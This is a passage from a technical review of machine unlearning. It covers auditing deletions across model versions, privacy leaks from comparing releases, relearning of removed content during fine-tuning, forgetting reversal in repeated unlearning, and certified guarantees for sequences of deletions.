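At a guaranteed $\varepsilon$ of 8, the test that used the weights and the correct phase had the highest bound. It was also the only test whose bound stayed above zero as the number of saved versions grew. Knowing the phase helped less than the theory might suggest, and at an $\varepsilon$ of 4 it made almost no difference. Later insertions gave higher bounds, whereas timing did not matter in the game with a mean.

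LiRA's poor result in the table doesn't show the dilution that the theory predicts, because the canary went in during the last phase and no later training could have weakened its trace. LiRA had the final version, which was also the version just after the insertion, but not the version before it. Part of its gap to the best test also comes from that test's access to the weights. The loss difference is a closer comparison because it needs only the canary's loss in two versions, and its AUC was just 0.025 higher than LiRA's at a guaranteed $\varepsilon$ of 8.

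Even the best bound, 0.49, is far below 8. The noise in DP-SGD hides most of the signal, but with about 950 runs of each kind and a correction for trying 99 thresholds, a test that never made a mistake could have given a bound on $\varepsilon$ of only about 4.6.

Each phase contained hundreds of training steps, so the experiment did not meet the condition that a release contain only one update. Michel and colleagues treated each phase as a single large step. This may have weakened the test, but the bound remains valid because it depends on measured error rates, not on the theory behind the score. Small updates leave a much clearer trace of each record. In a separate experiment with ten updates of 64 records each and no privacy noise, the test on the weights had an AUC of almost 1.0, while comparing the first and last versions gave about 0.80.

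### From insertion to deletion

The isolation result concerns insertion, and Michel and colleagues tested no deletions, so applying the result to deletions is an inference. The inference is sound for a mean, because removing a record reverses adding it, but it is less certain for a neural network. The insertion test relies on knowing how ordinary training responds to a record, but each approximate unlearning method changes the weights in its own way. If the owner deletes a record by replaying training from an old checkpoint, the new version is not derived from the version just before it, which breaks one of the conditions for isolation.

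Still, as in the toy model, the reason to keep the versions on both sides of a deletion is that the effects of any other training between them mix with the effect of the deletion. For a record that arrived in round 3 and the owner deleted in round 8 as part of a mixed release, the following versions would be useful.

| Version | Use in the audit |
|---|---|
| End of round 2 | Shows how the model treated the record before training on it |
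| End of round 3 | Shows whether the audit can detect the record when its trace is fresh |
| End of round 7 | Shows whether the record was still detectable before the deletion |
| Round 8, after the deletion and before the update | Shows the effect of the deletion alone |
| Round 8, as published | Shows what the released model does |

If the owner can keep only a few versions, those from the end of round 7 and the middle of round 8 isolate the effect of the deletion, and the published version is available anyway. The end of round 7 matters because the updates in rounds 4 to 7 may already have weakened the record's trace. An auditor who compared round 3 with round 8 could mistake that earlier weakening for an effect of the deletion.

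The version from the middle of round 8 is the easiest to lose, because the owner never publishes it. *TAPE* treats the versions before and after unlearning as inevitable products of the process, but in a mixed release the owner has to save the version after unlearning before training continues. If the method deletes and updates in the same training steps, that version never exists, and the auditor needs control models instead. Storage is a smaller obstacle, since all five versions would need 55 gigabytes at 11 gigabytes per checkpoint, the size for Abdullah X's largest model.

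### What a pair of versions can expose

In the toy example, the auditor who confirmed the deletion also learned the deleted value. Chen and colleagues showed with their attack, UnLeak, that this can happen with real models. An outsider who queries a model before and after a deletion can test whether a person's record was in the old training data but not in the new. If the model was trained on the records of patients with a certain disease, a successful test would reveal that person's diagnosis, and the deletion request would have caused the leak.

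The effect was strongest for models that leaked little to begin with. On a decision tree that generalised well, an ordinary membership attack on the original model had an AUC close to 0.5, but an attack using both versions reached 0.89. In 85% of cases, the attacker was more confident of the right answer with both versions than with the original alone. The attack also worked when the owner deleted several records together. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues) also describes unlearning as amplifying privacy exposure.

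Chen and colleagues tested four defences and found that three worked: publishing only the predicted label, smoothing the probabilities with temperature scaling, and training with differential privacy. Publishing only the highest probabilities did not work, even when the owner released just one. The defences that hide or blur the probabilities would also hamper an auditor, since LiRA, RMIA and IAM all need those probabilities. An owner could restrict what the public sees and give the auditor full access under a duty of confidentiality. The auditor usually knows the forget set already, so it would learn little new about who asked for deletion by comparing two versions.

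The auditor may still learn about people who did not ask for their data to be deleted. *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026) proves a result about this risk for an auditor who follows the rules but is curious about the retained records. This auditor queries only the unlearned model, so the result applies even without a second version.

In their setting, a dishonest owner carries out only a fraction $\eta$ of the change in weights that the deletion requires. Let $a$ be the probability that the auditor rejects an honest deletion and $b$ the probability that the auditor accepts a partial one. Let $A$ be the advantage the audit gives the auditor in guessing whether a certain record $z$ is in the retain set, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means certainty. Then, for a training set of $N$ records,

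$$A \ge \min(\kappa, 1)\,(1 - a - b) - \text{error terms}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{|\rho|}{1 - \eta}\cdot\frac{\|g_z\|}{\|G_F\|}$$

Here $g_z$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$, and $G_F$ is the sum of the gradients on the forget set. We measure their lengths on a scale that accounts for the curvature of the loss. The number $\rho$ is 1 or −1 if the two gradients lie along the same line and 0 if they are unrelated. The error terms shrink towards zero as $N$ grows, if the number of queries and the noise stay fixed.

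The proof uses a first-order approximation, in which the effect of an incomplete deletion on the model's answer to a query depends on how closely the query's gradient aligns with $G_F$. The effect of having $z$ in the retain set depends in the same way on $g_z$. If $g_z$ and $G_F$ are aligned, any query that is good at detecting an incomplete deletion is also good at detecting whether $z$ is in the retain set. For example, if $\kappa = 0.2$ and the two error rates add up to 0.1, the main term gives an advantage of 0.18.

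The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The loss is convex in the weights, with a single minimum. This holds for regularised logistic regression but not for deep networks.
- The owner unlearns in one step with a particular certified method.
- The auditor receives answers with normally distributed noise and never sees weights or gradients.
- The auditor chooses queries without reference to $z$, and $\rho$ is not zero.

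Tang and colleagues defend the assumption about queries. They argue that an auditor could avoid exposing retained records only if it knew their gradients, and that to know the gradients it would already have to know the records.

The result is weaker than it may appear because it holds in the limit of large $N$. If the forget set stays the same size while $N$ grows, each deletion has less effect on the model's answers. With fixed noise and a fixed number of queries, the auditor eventually can't detect a partial deletion, so $a + b$ approaches 1 and the guaranteed leak approaches zero. If the forget set grows too, $\kappa$ tends to shrink, and in the team's tests it fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the forget set's size. Tang and colleagues recommend reading the bound as evidence that a leak exists, not as a tight estimate of its size.

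Their experiments suggest that the leak is uneven. With logistic regression on artificial data, most retained records had gradients almost unrelated to the forget set's, but a few were much more exposed. For the most exposed records, $\kappa$ was at least about 0.2 when the forget set was at most a tenth of the data. The evidence for neural networks is only experimental, and comes from audits of up to 30 queries on networks trained on Purchase-100 and CIFAR-10. More queries reduced the auditor's errors but also let the auditor infer more about a retained record. The leak was larger when all the deleted images came from the same class as that record.

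It is difficult to limit what an audit leaks about the retained records. Adding noise to the answers protects those records but weakens the audit equally, and an auditor can offset the noise with more queries. Differential privacy during training limits the leak but also hides incomplete deletions, and the tests in *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* suggest that its protection may not hold after the deletion itself. Cryptographic proofs that the owner ran the agreed procedure would expose less, although Tang and colleagues cite research showing that a dishonest owner can forge some of them. The owner can at least limit the number of queries and share the sensitive pairs of versions only with the auditor.

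## Does a removed record stay removed when fine-tuning continues?

An audit covers one version of a model, and the next update produces another. Later training can bring back records that the owner seemed to have removed, so a deletion that passed its audit can fail a later one. Training can also erase the trace of records that nobody deleted, which can make an owner who ignored a deletion request look compliant.

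### Records that fade without a deletion

In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) used privacy attacks to measure how models forget records as training continues. They count a record as forgotten if, $k$ steps after the training algorithm last used it, a given attack succeeds no more often than a chosen rate. They trained one model with some extra records and another without them, continued training both on the same ordinary data, and tracked how long an attack could tell the two apart.

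An image classifier trained on ImageNet received the extra images ten times each at epoch 50. The attack's precision took another ten epochs, or about 50,000 steps, to fall to roughly 65%. For a speech-recognition model, the team inserted invented phrases 20 times each and removed them after 50,000 steps. They measured exposure, which is higher when the model prefers the inserted phrase to other candidates:

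$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of candidates}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the inserted phrase})$$

Exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 in the next 10,000 steps, equivalent to a phrase dropping from the top 1 in 16,000 candidates to the top 1 in 50. After another 40,000 steps, exposure was about 2, slightly above the level for phrases the model had never seen. A language model with 110 million weights lost its inserted sequences within 10,000 steps.

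Records faded more slowly if the model had trained on them many times or if they were hard to predict. A record also lasted longer if the step size dropped soon after the model trained on it, because the smaller steps overwrote less of it. But difficulty alone doesn't predict how long a record lasts. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes work by Maini and colleagues in which fine-tuned classifiers forgot noisy examples quickly but atypical ones slowly.

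Jagielski and colleagues trace fading to randomness in the later training. They prove this for a model that estimates a mean by gradient descent. Two runs start from the same weights, take one step on the record $v$ or on its opposite $-v$, and then train on random records with covariance $\Sigma$. After $k$ further steps, the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ between the two distributions of models, a measure of how easily an attacker can distinguish them, is at most

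$$\frac{2\alpha}{k}\,v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$$

Doubling the number of steps halves the bound, while doubling $v$ quadruples it. An unusual record therefore needs far more later training to reach the same bound.

Without that randomness, the trace can last. In one test, an attacker who knew the whole training set and the batch order could simulate training with and without the extra records. The attack was still 97% accurate after 95 epochs for records the model had seen in epoch 5. An auditor with logs as complete as Abdullah X's could use the same approach. A record has therefore faded when a particular attack can no longer find it, which is a weaker condition than exact unlearning.

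These experiments date from 2022 and used small models by current standards. More recently, Gulati and Wunder used a routine update as a control and found that it alone produced 6% to 13% of the loss change from a full deletion. Fading on this scale would be too small to be mistaken for a deletion after one update, but it could accumulate over many.

### How harmless data can bring a record back

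Benign relearning is the return of unlearned content after fine-tuning on data that does not contain it. In one early example, Shengyuan Hu and colleagues made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then fine-tuned it on general descriptions of the characters, after which it reproduced the passage.

Researchers had mostly thought that fine-tuning brings back removed text when the fine-tuning data shares its topic. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that shared syntax matters more. They first re-examined BLUR, a benchmark whose results had supported the topic explanation. Its fine-tuning sets differed in size, so a fixed number of passes gave the larger sets more training steps. When every set was given the same number of steps and scored at the step where it brought back the most, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. On the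 Harry Potter questions, even "Lorem ipsum" filler brought back about as much as text about Harry Potter.

Their main experiment used a 7-billion-weight Llama-2 model fine-tuned on the TOFU facts about invented authors. The team made it unlearn ten authors with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB, then tested whether it could still answer questions such as "What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City?" They compared two fine-tuning sets:

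- The *same-topic* set asked other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born or what they wrote.
- The *same-form* set asked for the full names of different authors, all from the retain set.

To check that the sets differed in form, the team measured how similar each one was to the test questions. They counted the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracted the result from 1 to get a similarity between 0 and 1. The average was 0.45 for the same-form set and 0.23 for the same-topic set.

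The table shows how often an unlearned model gave the exact forgotten name, along with results for a model never trained on the ten authors.

| Fine-tuning steps | Unlearned, same-topic set | Unlearned, same-form set | Retrained, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The same-form set contains only retained records, which an owner could legitimately use in any update. The same-topic set contains other records about the deleted authors, which an owner should no longer have, but fine-tuning on it restored nothing. The rates are based on few questions. They are all multiples of 10%, which would fit one question for each of the ten authors.

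Yoon and colleagues explain why removed names return by splitting each answer into a template ("The full name of the author is ...") and a keyword, the name itself. Unlearning raised the loss more on the template than on the name, so the model became less likely to answer in that form but kept much of the fact. When the team supplied the template, the model gave the right name about 90% of the time. Fine-tuning on other authors' names restores the template, and the model then produces the forgotten names again.

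To prevent this, the team paraphrases the forget set's questions in many forms before unlearning. After 50 unlearning steps on the paraphrases, fine-tuning on the same-form set no longer restored any names. The average utility score on retained facts also improved from 0.16 to 0.31, but that is still low, so part of the resistance to relearning may come from general damage to the model.

Two further tests support the idea that the form of the fine-tuning text affects how much forgotten knowledge returns. The first used Harry Potter questions on a model that had learned the books in pretraining. Fine-tuning on the on-topic text restored little, even though the text contained answers to five of the ten questions, while fine-tuning on similar questions about other fictional worlds restored a lot. In the second test, the forget set was a collection of scientific articles, and nonsense text that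 imitated the articles' sentences restored more than nonsense that imitated the test questions.

### The retrained model needs the same update

The zeros in the last column of the table show that the retrained model learned none of the names from the same fine-tuning. The unlearned model must therefore still have held the names before fine-tuning, rather than learning them from the fine-tuning data, so the result is evidence that the deletion failed.

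In other cases, new data really can teach a model what its owner removed. Suppose an owner removes a news article about a merger, and the next update contains another newspaper's report of it. The unlearned model can then answer questions about the merger again, but so can a model that never saw the deleted article. If $\mathrm{Up}$ is the update and $S$ is any score that rises as the model does better on the forget set, the return that counts against the deletion is

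$$E = S(\mathrm{Up}(\theta_{\text{un}})) - S(\mathrm{Up}(\theta_{\text{rt}}))$$

where $\theta_{\text{un}}$ is the unlearned model and $\theta_{\text{rt}}$ the retrained one. If both models answer 40% of the merger questions after the update, $E$ is zero. An auditor who used the retrained model from before the update would count the whole 40% as a failure.

An $E$ of zero after one update does not prove that the record is gone. In Yoon and colleagues' table, $E$ was zero at every step with the same-topic set, although the names were still in the model. To look for such traces, the auditor can run a stress test by fine-tuning copies of both models on retained records that resemble the forget set in form. The auditor should measure the rate at several points during this fine-tuning, because in the same table it peaked at 23 steps.

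### Later deletions can undo earlier ones

Deleting more records also trains the model further, and this too can bring back records removed earlier. Park, Shin and Woo (2026), in *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, call this forgetting reversal. They ran three phases of unlearning on image classifiers, each starting from the previous phase's model, and repeated the series with three different choices of data. In each phase, a CIFAR-100 classifier was made to forget three more of its 100 classes. The table gives its accuracy on test images from forgotten classes.

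| Method | First three classes, after phase 1 | Same classes, after phase 2 | First six classes, after phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCRUB | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| SalUn | 1.3% | 16.1% | 16.8% |
| Boundary shrink | 12.9% | 45.3% | 36.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.3% | 68.8% | 65.4% |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SAFER | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An auditor who checked SalUn only on the newest request would have missed the problem, because after phase 3 its accuracy on the three classes it had just forgotten was 0.9%. On VGGFace2, a face dataset, its accuracy on the first three people rose from 0.7% to 37.8% after the second phase.

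Park and colleagues suggest that each new round of unlearning moves the boundaries between classes, making previously forgotten images recognisable again. Later rounds do nothing to prevent this because they no longer have access to those images. The team's method, SAFER, pushes the score of a forgotten image's original class well below the best score among the retained classes, so the boundaries can move further before the image becomes recognisable again. It also keeps each retained class tightly clustered.

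A low score on old forget sets can reflect a general loss of accuracy rather than targeted forgetting. After three phases on VGGFace2, the model treated with SSD recognised none of the forgotten people, but its accuracy on the retained people had fallen to 2%.

Deleting whole classes is also easy to judge, since accuracy on them should be zero. The harder test used MUFAC, a set of face photographs labelled by age group. Each phase removed 20 people, but the classifier still had to recognise every age group, so even a model retrained without them guesses many of their age groups correctly. The table shows accuracy on their photographs.

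| Method | First 20 people, after phase 1 | Same people, after phase 2 | First 40 people, after phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 73.7% | 61.7% | 66.8% |
| SalUn | 21.3% | 27.8% | 52.3% |
| SCRUB | 76.5% | 76.7% | 87.2% |
| SAFER | 71.9% | 76.0% | 78.7% |

Park and colleagues measure reversal as the average rise in accuracy on earlier forget sets from one phase to the next, but a rise needs to be compared with a retrained model from the same phase. SalUn does badly on their measure here because its accuracy rises from 21% to 52%. The retrained model scores 67%, so SalUn started far too low and moved closer to it. SAFER's rise is smaller but more worrying, because its accuracy went from 2 points below the retrained model's to 12 points above. The size of that gap is uncertain, since there were three repeats and the retrained models themselves differed by 12 points on the same 20 people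 between the first two phases. In an extension to five phases, SAFER's overall similarity to retraining did not keep falling.

### Three hundred requests to a language model

In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested much longer series of deletion requests on five language models with up to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on 600 invented texts containing personal information, copyrighted material or harmful content, then made up to 300 requests one after another. They compared the results with a copy of the base model fine-tuned only on the retained texts.

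For each model, they computed the geometric mean of three measures on the forget set: the probability of the correct answer, its overlap with the model's answer, and the share of correct tokens. If $F$ is this mean for the unlearned model and $F_{\text{ref}}$ the mean for the reference, the forget degree is

$$\text{F.D.} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \left|\frac{F}{F_{\text{ref}}} - 1\right|\right)$$

A score of 1 means the two models do equally well on the forget set. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. NPO+KL adds a penalty for changing the model's answers on retained data. ALKN and O³ are earlier methods for repeated unlearning requests.

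| Method | 60 requests | 180 requests | 300 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO+KL | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ALKN | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| O³ | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| FIT | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

Gradient ascent scores zero because it damaged the model so badly that the model could no longer solve any of the mathematics problems in a standard test. FIT, the team's method, skips redundant parts of new requests, chooses a gentler or harsher unlearning method for each request, and changes only the quarter of the layers that matter most to that request. After 300 requests, FIT had the highest forget degree of any method tested on this model.

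The forget degree does not show the direction of an error. A score of 0.73 can mean that the model does 27% better on the forget set than it should, or 27% worse. The published table also gives one score per stage, with no separate figures for the earliest requests. Suppose every forgotten text has the same reference score, and the model relearns the texts from the first 60 of 300 requests until all three measures are 50% too high on them. If the model matches the reference on the other 240, the overall excess is only 10% and the forget degree is still 0.90. An auditor should therefore score old and new requests separately.

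Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned the unlearned models on retained texts, on unrelated texts and on a mixture. FIT had the highest forget degree after fine-tuning on the mixture and remained competitive in the other two tests.

### Reapplying a stored change

If fine-tuning brings a record back, the owner can try to remove it again. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, propose doing this without repeating the unlearning. Their method, K-FADE, raises the loss on the forget set while using an estimate of the loss's curvature to change the model's answers on retained data as little as possible. The owner stores the resulting change in the weights and adds it to a later fine-tuned version:

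$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (\theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The owner can apply the stored weight change to a later version of the model with one addition and without access to the forget set. The later version must have the same design, and the owner must keep the change, which can be large. K-FADE usually alters weights in the feed-forward layers, which make up 52% of a 7-billion-weight Mistral model.

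McKinney and colleagues found that the stored change often still worked after fine-tuning, and worked better than changes stored from other methods. They offer no formal guarantee. They designed K-FADE for developers who want to suppress unwanted outputs, and explicitly exclude cases where people withdraw their data.

In the one-weight model, reapplying a stored change after further training removes too much. Training on A and F gives a weight of 2.25, and correctly deleting F returns it to 0.5, so the stored change is −1.75. An update on B moves the version that still contains F to 2.125. Adding the stored change then gives 0.375, but the replay reference is 1.25. As with the recorded change in Rezaei and colleagues' method, later training had already halved the effect. The error is larger if the owner applies the update to the correctly unlearned model, which brings it to 1.25, and then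 adds the change again, which lowers it to −0.5. An owner should therefore reapply a change only after an audit finds that the deleted record's influence has returned, and then check for over-unlearning.

### Refreshing a cached gradient

Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, start from a different problem. Most unlearning methods need the forget set, so companies that process requests in batches may keep the data for months after someone asks for its deletion. Their method, RELOAD, lets the owner erase the records at once. At the end of training, the owner saves the gradient of the total loss on all the data. When a request arrives, subtraction gives the gradient of the records that are already gone:

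$$\nabla L(F) = \nabla L(D) - \nabla L(D \setminus F)$$

RELOAD takes one step of gradient ascent in this direction, resets the weights it identifies as most closely tied to the forget set, and fine-tunes on retained data. Removing information about a person from a 7-billion-weight Llama-2 model took under eight minutes.

The subtraction is valid only if both gradients are computed at the same weights. Suppose the one-weight model fits A ($y = 1$) and F ($y = 4$) equally, with a weight of 2.5. The total gradient is 0 and A's is 3, so subtraction correctly gives −3 for F. If an update then moves the weight to 2.2, F's true gradient is −3.6, but subtracting A's new gradient from the old total gives −2.4. The owner must therefore recompute the total gradient on all current data after every update, before the next deletion request arrives.

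Refreshing the gradient prepares RELOAD for future requests, but doesn't help it remove a record again after the owner has erased it. The new total no longer includes that record, so the subtraction gives no information about it. If a later update restores the record's influence on the model, RELOAD can't compute the direction needed to remove it.

### When to repeat an audit

The evidence suggests that after each update or deletion, the auditor should test each forget set separately, including earlier ones, against a reference model trained without any of the deleted records and given the same updates. The same reference model can be used for all the forget sets. The MUFAC results show that the comparison also needs a margin for chance variation in the reference model's scores.

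The work required by the full rule grows quickly. With one deletion batch and one release a week, a year requires $52 \times 53/2 = 1{,}378$ tests. If each has a false positive rate of 1%, the auditor can expect about 14 false alarms even if every deletion was perfect. Keeping the reference up to date takes an extra training run for every update, and each new deletion requires replaying part of the reference's history. An owner with enough compute to do that every week could release the reference instead.

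A workable schedule could use the full comparison at intervals and a cheaper screen in between. The screen compares each old forget set's score with its score just after the deletion. Comparing only with the previous release could miss a return that builds up slowly. A marked improvement triggers a full comparison, which can tell a failed deletion from new data that teaches the same facts. Some events justify a full comparison without waiting for the screen:

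- an update whose records share the form of a forget set, in view of Yoon and colleagues' results;
- another deletion by a method with known reversals, such as SalUn;
- an update with unusually large steps or many passes over the data.

Recently learned records deserve extra attention, since local unlearning methods tend to remove them more slowly.

### Testing for records that nobody may keep

Repeated audits need the deleted records, but the purpose of a deletion request is usually to make the company stop holding them. Newatia and colleagues read European law as allowing temporary storage for unlearning. Keeping the records for years of audits would be much harder to justify.

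Substitutes for the records can carry some of the same risk. FIT compares each new request with embeddings, numerical summaries of the texts in earlier requests, so the model's owner keeps a trace of everything it has deleted. K-FADE stores a change that restores the original model when subtracted from the unlearned one. RELOAD's cached gradient combines all records, and Newatia and colleagues argue that reconstructing individuals from it is difficult in practice. But when a request covers one person, RELOAD's subtraction isolates that person's gradient, which should make their data easier to reconstruct than from the combined gradient. The owner can reduce this risk by destroying the old gradient once the deletion is complete.

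An auditor can test for a deleted class with fresh examples, as Park and colleagues did with test images, but a single person's record has no such replacement. That person could keep a copy and submit it for each test, and the auditor could erase it afterwards, but few people are likely to do this for years.

Invented records are more practical. The owner adds some to each update and deletes a few with every batch of real requests. Copies can be kept indefinitely because the records belong to nobody, so the auditor can test for them after every release. They should resemble the real records in form and in how often the model trains on them, because both affect how records fade and return. The auditor should choose them and not tell the owner which they are, or the owner could delete those more carefully than real ones. The results show how well the owner's deletions last in general, but one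 person's record could still return unnoticed.

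## What can be guaranteed over a long series of additions and deletions?

Even repeated audits cover only the releases and records that the auditor tests. Certified unlearning methods instead come with a mathematical proof that the result is close to retraining, usually in the sense of $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning. Most of these proofs cover one batch of deletions from a finished model and don't automatically hold when the owner repeats the method every week.

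### Why a guarantee for one deletion does not cover a series

A certified method usually moves the weights close to those of a retrained model, then adds enough random noise to hide the remaining error. In *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026) study what happens when an owner repeats this process many times. Their method takes Newton steps, which use the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate where its minimum lies. Near the minimum, each step roughly squares the error.

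A simplified calculation shows how errors carry over. Each deletion inherits the error $e_{k-1}$ that the previous one left. Removing another record also moves the retrained model by some distance $s$. If the owner continues from the published model, its noise adds a further distance $z$. In units where a Newton step exactly squares the error, the worst-case error after $J$ steps is

$$e_k = (e_{k-1} + s + z)^{2^J}$$

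The table uses $s = 0.1$, and $z = 0.2$ where the noise carries over.

| Deletion | One step, no noise carried over | One step, noise carried over | Two steps, noise carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.09 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.31 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 1.08 | 0.009 |

With one step and no noise carried over, the error settles at a low level. If the noise carries over, the error keeps growing with one step, and by the tenth deletion it is 12 times as large as after the first. Adding a second step stops this growth.

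Several releases can also reveal more together than each does alone. Suppose a leftover error shifts every release by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, always in the same direction. From one release, an attacker can tell the unlearned model from a retrained one with an AUC of only 0.53. Averaging 400 releases makes the noise 20 times smaller, and the AUC rises to 0.92. Keeping the same protection over $T$ releases requires noise that grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$.

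Shang and colleagues therefore distinguish a pointwise guarantee, which covers each release on its own, from a pathwise guarantee, which covers the whole sequence. They also distinguish owners who keep an unpublished, noise-free model as the starting point for the next deletion from owners who keep only the published model. Keeping only the published model is stricter, because a hidden model may still hold traces of deleted records. The table gives the number of Newton steps that suffice for each deletion and the noise added to each weight, for $n$ training records and $T$ deletions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

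| Model the owner keeps | Guarantee | Newton steps | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished | Pointwise | 1 | $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| Unpublished | Pathwise | 2 | $\sqrt{T}/n$ |
| Published only | Pointwise | 2 | $1/n$ |
| Published only | Pathwise | 3 | $\sqrt{T}/n$ |

These results hold with high probability even if the owner eventually deletes a fixed share of the data. At these noise levels, this method can't use fewer steps in the worst case.

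In an experiment with logistic regression, researchers deleted 300 of 1,200 artificial records one at a time, keeping only the published model. With pathwise noise, the model entering the last deletion was on average about 3,350 times as far from the retrained model as the method allows. Most of that distance was noise from the previous release. One Newton step reduced the distance to 139 times the allowed limit, and the finished update reduced it to 0.03 times the limit before new noise was added.

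The proofs assume a convex loss with a penalty that gives it a single minimum, normally distributed inputs, and a starting model that exactly minimizes the penalized loss. They cover deletions but not additions. They also assume that requests do not depend on the published models, but in practice someone may ask for deletion because a published model revealed something about them. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) lets each request have its own $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, but makes the same assumption about requests.

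### Guarantees when new data keep arriving

Hu and colleagues also cover additions. They require that, from each deletion until the next, the learner's outputs stay within a fixed Rényi divergence of the outputs of a learner that skipped every record deleted so far. This keeps earlier deletions protected along with the latest one.

Their passive algorithm trains as usual and adds noise only when a deletion request arrives. It relies on three properties of the training:

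- Each new model depends only on the previous model and the newest data.
- Training on one record moves the weights by at most a known distance $\Delta$.
- Training two models on the same new record multiplies the distance between them by at most $\gamma$, where $\gamma \le 1$.

If a record arrived in round $u$ and its owner asks for deletion in round $\tau$, the model is therefore at most $\gamma^{\tau - u}\Delta$ away from one trained without the record, and the noise only has to be large enough to mask that gap.

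In the one-weight model, F moves the weight by 1.75 if it arrives after A. Training on B then halves this gap to 0.875, because $\gamma = 1/2$. For a first deletion, adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\text{gap}/\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ keeps the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ at $\alpha\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the owner needs noise with a standard deviation of 0.875 after training on B, or half that after one more update. Later deletions need extra noise because the guarantee has to hold for all the deletions.

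Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues measured this fading, but here a proof limits how much of the record's influence remains, and noise hides what does. How fast the gap shrinks depends on the loss. If its greatest curvature is 10 times its smallest, $\gamma$ is about 0.82, and under 2% of the gap remains after 20 updates. If the ratio is 1,000, 96% remains after the same number. For a loss that is convex but may have flat directions, $\gamma$ is 1, so the proof shows only that the gap doesn't grow.

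The active algorithm uses more computation to reduce the noise. When a request arrives, it takes gradient steps on all the earlier data to bring the model near the minimum, then takes more steps without the deleted records, and finally adds noise. It needs the old data and a strongly convex loss, which curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction.

Hu and colleagues judge accuracy by regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed model in hindsight. For strongly convex losses, retraining after every deletion gives regret of order $\log T$ over $T$ rounds, but each deletion takes as many steps as there have been rounds. Discarding the model and starting again takes one step per deletion, but regret grows to order $k\log T$ for $k$ deletions. The passive algorithm also takes one step, and its regret is of order $\log T + k^2$ plus a term for the noise. Hu and colleagues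 describe it as better than restarting by a factor of $k$, but that can't hold once $k$ exceeds $\log T$. With a million rounds and 100 deletions, $k^2$ is 10,000 and $k\log T$ is about 1,400, so restarting has the smaller regret bound unless the omitted constants reverse the comparison.

### Protecting the releases from before the deletion

The guarantee from Hu and colleagues does not cover someone who kept an earlier release. Kaplan and colleagues illustrate this problem using a system that publishes the number of records it holds. In their six-round example, the answers are 1, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1. If $b$ had never arrived, every answer would have been 1. From round 5 onward, the answers are the same in both histories, as exact retraining requires, but anyone who saw the full sequence can still tell that two records were added and later deleted.

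They therefore ask for two properties, retroactivity and differential privacy. Retroactivity requires all answers after a deletion to have the same joint distribution they would have had if the record had never arrived. Differential privacy must hold for the entire sequence of answers, including those from before the deletion.

The guarantee needs to be joint because checking each round separately can miss a leak. Suppose a system publishes a random bit in round 5, then repeats it in round 6 if $b$ once existed and reverses it otherwise. Each bit alone is a fair coin flip, but the pair reveals whether $b$ existed.

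For counts and other sums, a known technique achieves both properties. It generates independent noise for blocks of rounds and adds to each answer the noise for the blocks that make up the history so far. For example, the answer in round 13 contains one noise term each for rounds 1 to 8, rounds 9 to 12 and round 13. Over 1,024 rounds, no answer contains more than 11 noise terms. The noise never depended on the data, so it contains no information about a deleted record. Kaplan and colleagues extend the result to histograms and some kinds of clustering, but not to training neural networks.

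Exact retraining can also endanger the privacy of people who never asked for deletion. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that for some tasks, an attacker who controls a few participants can reconstruct essentially all the training data under any definition of unlearning that perfect retraining satisfies.

Stewart (2025), in *Mo' Memory, Mo' Problems*, handles repeated deletions with a budget. The owner decides in advance on a total privacy loss $\rho$ and a maximum of $m$ deletions, and each deletion uses $\rho/m$. If one deletion can change the weights by at most $S$, the noise needs a standard deviation of

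$$\sigma = S\sqrt{\frac{m}{2\rho}}$$

Allowing four times as many deletions doubles the noise added for each one. When the budget runs out, the system rejects further deletions and the model must be retrained. New records can make the model more accurate and so better able to tolerate noise, but they do not restore the budget.

Kaplan and colleagues' mechanism requires the number of rounds to be known in advance but sets no limit on deletions within them. Stewart's method trains a predictive model, which is closer to what most owners need, but it guarantees only that each deletion resembles retraining. It also requires strong convexity, and the published experiment tests only additions.

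### Assumptions that deep networks break

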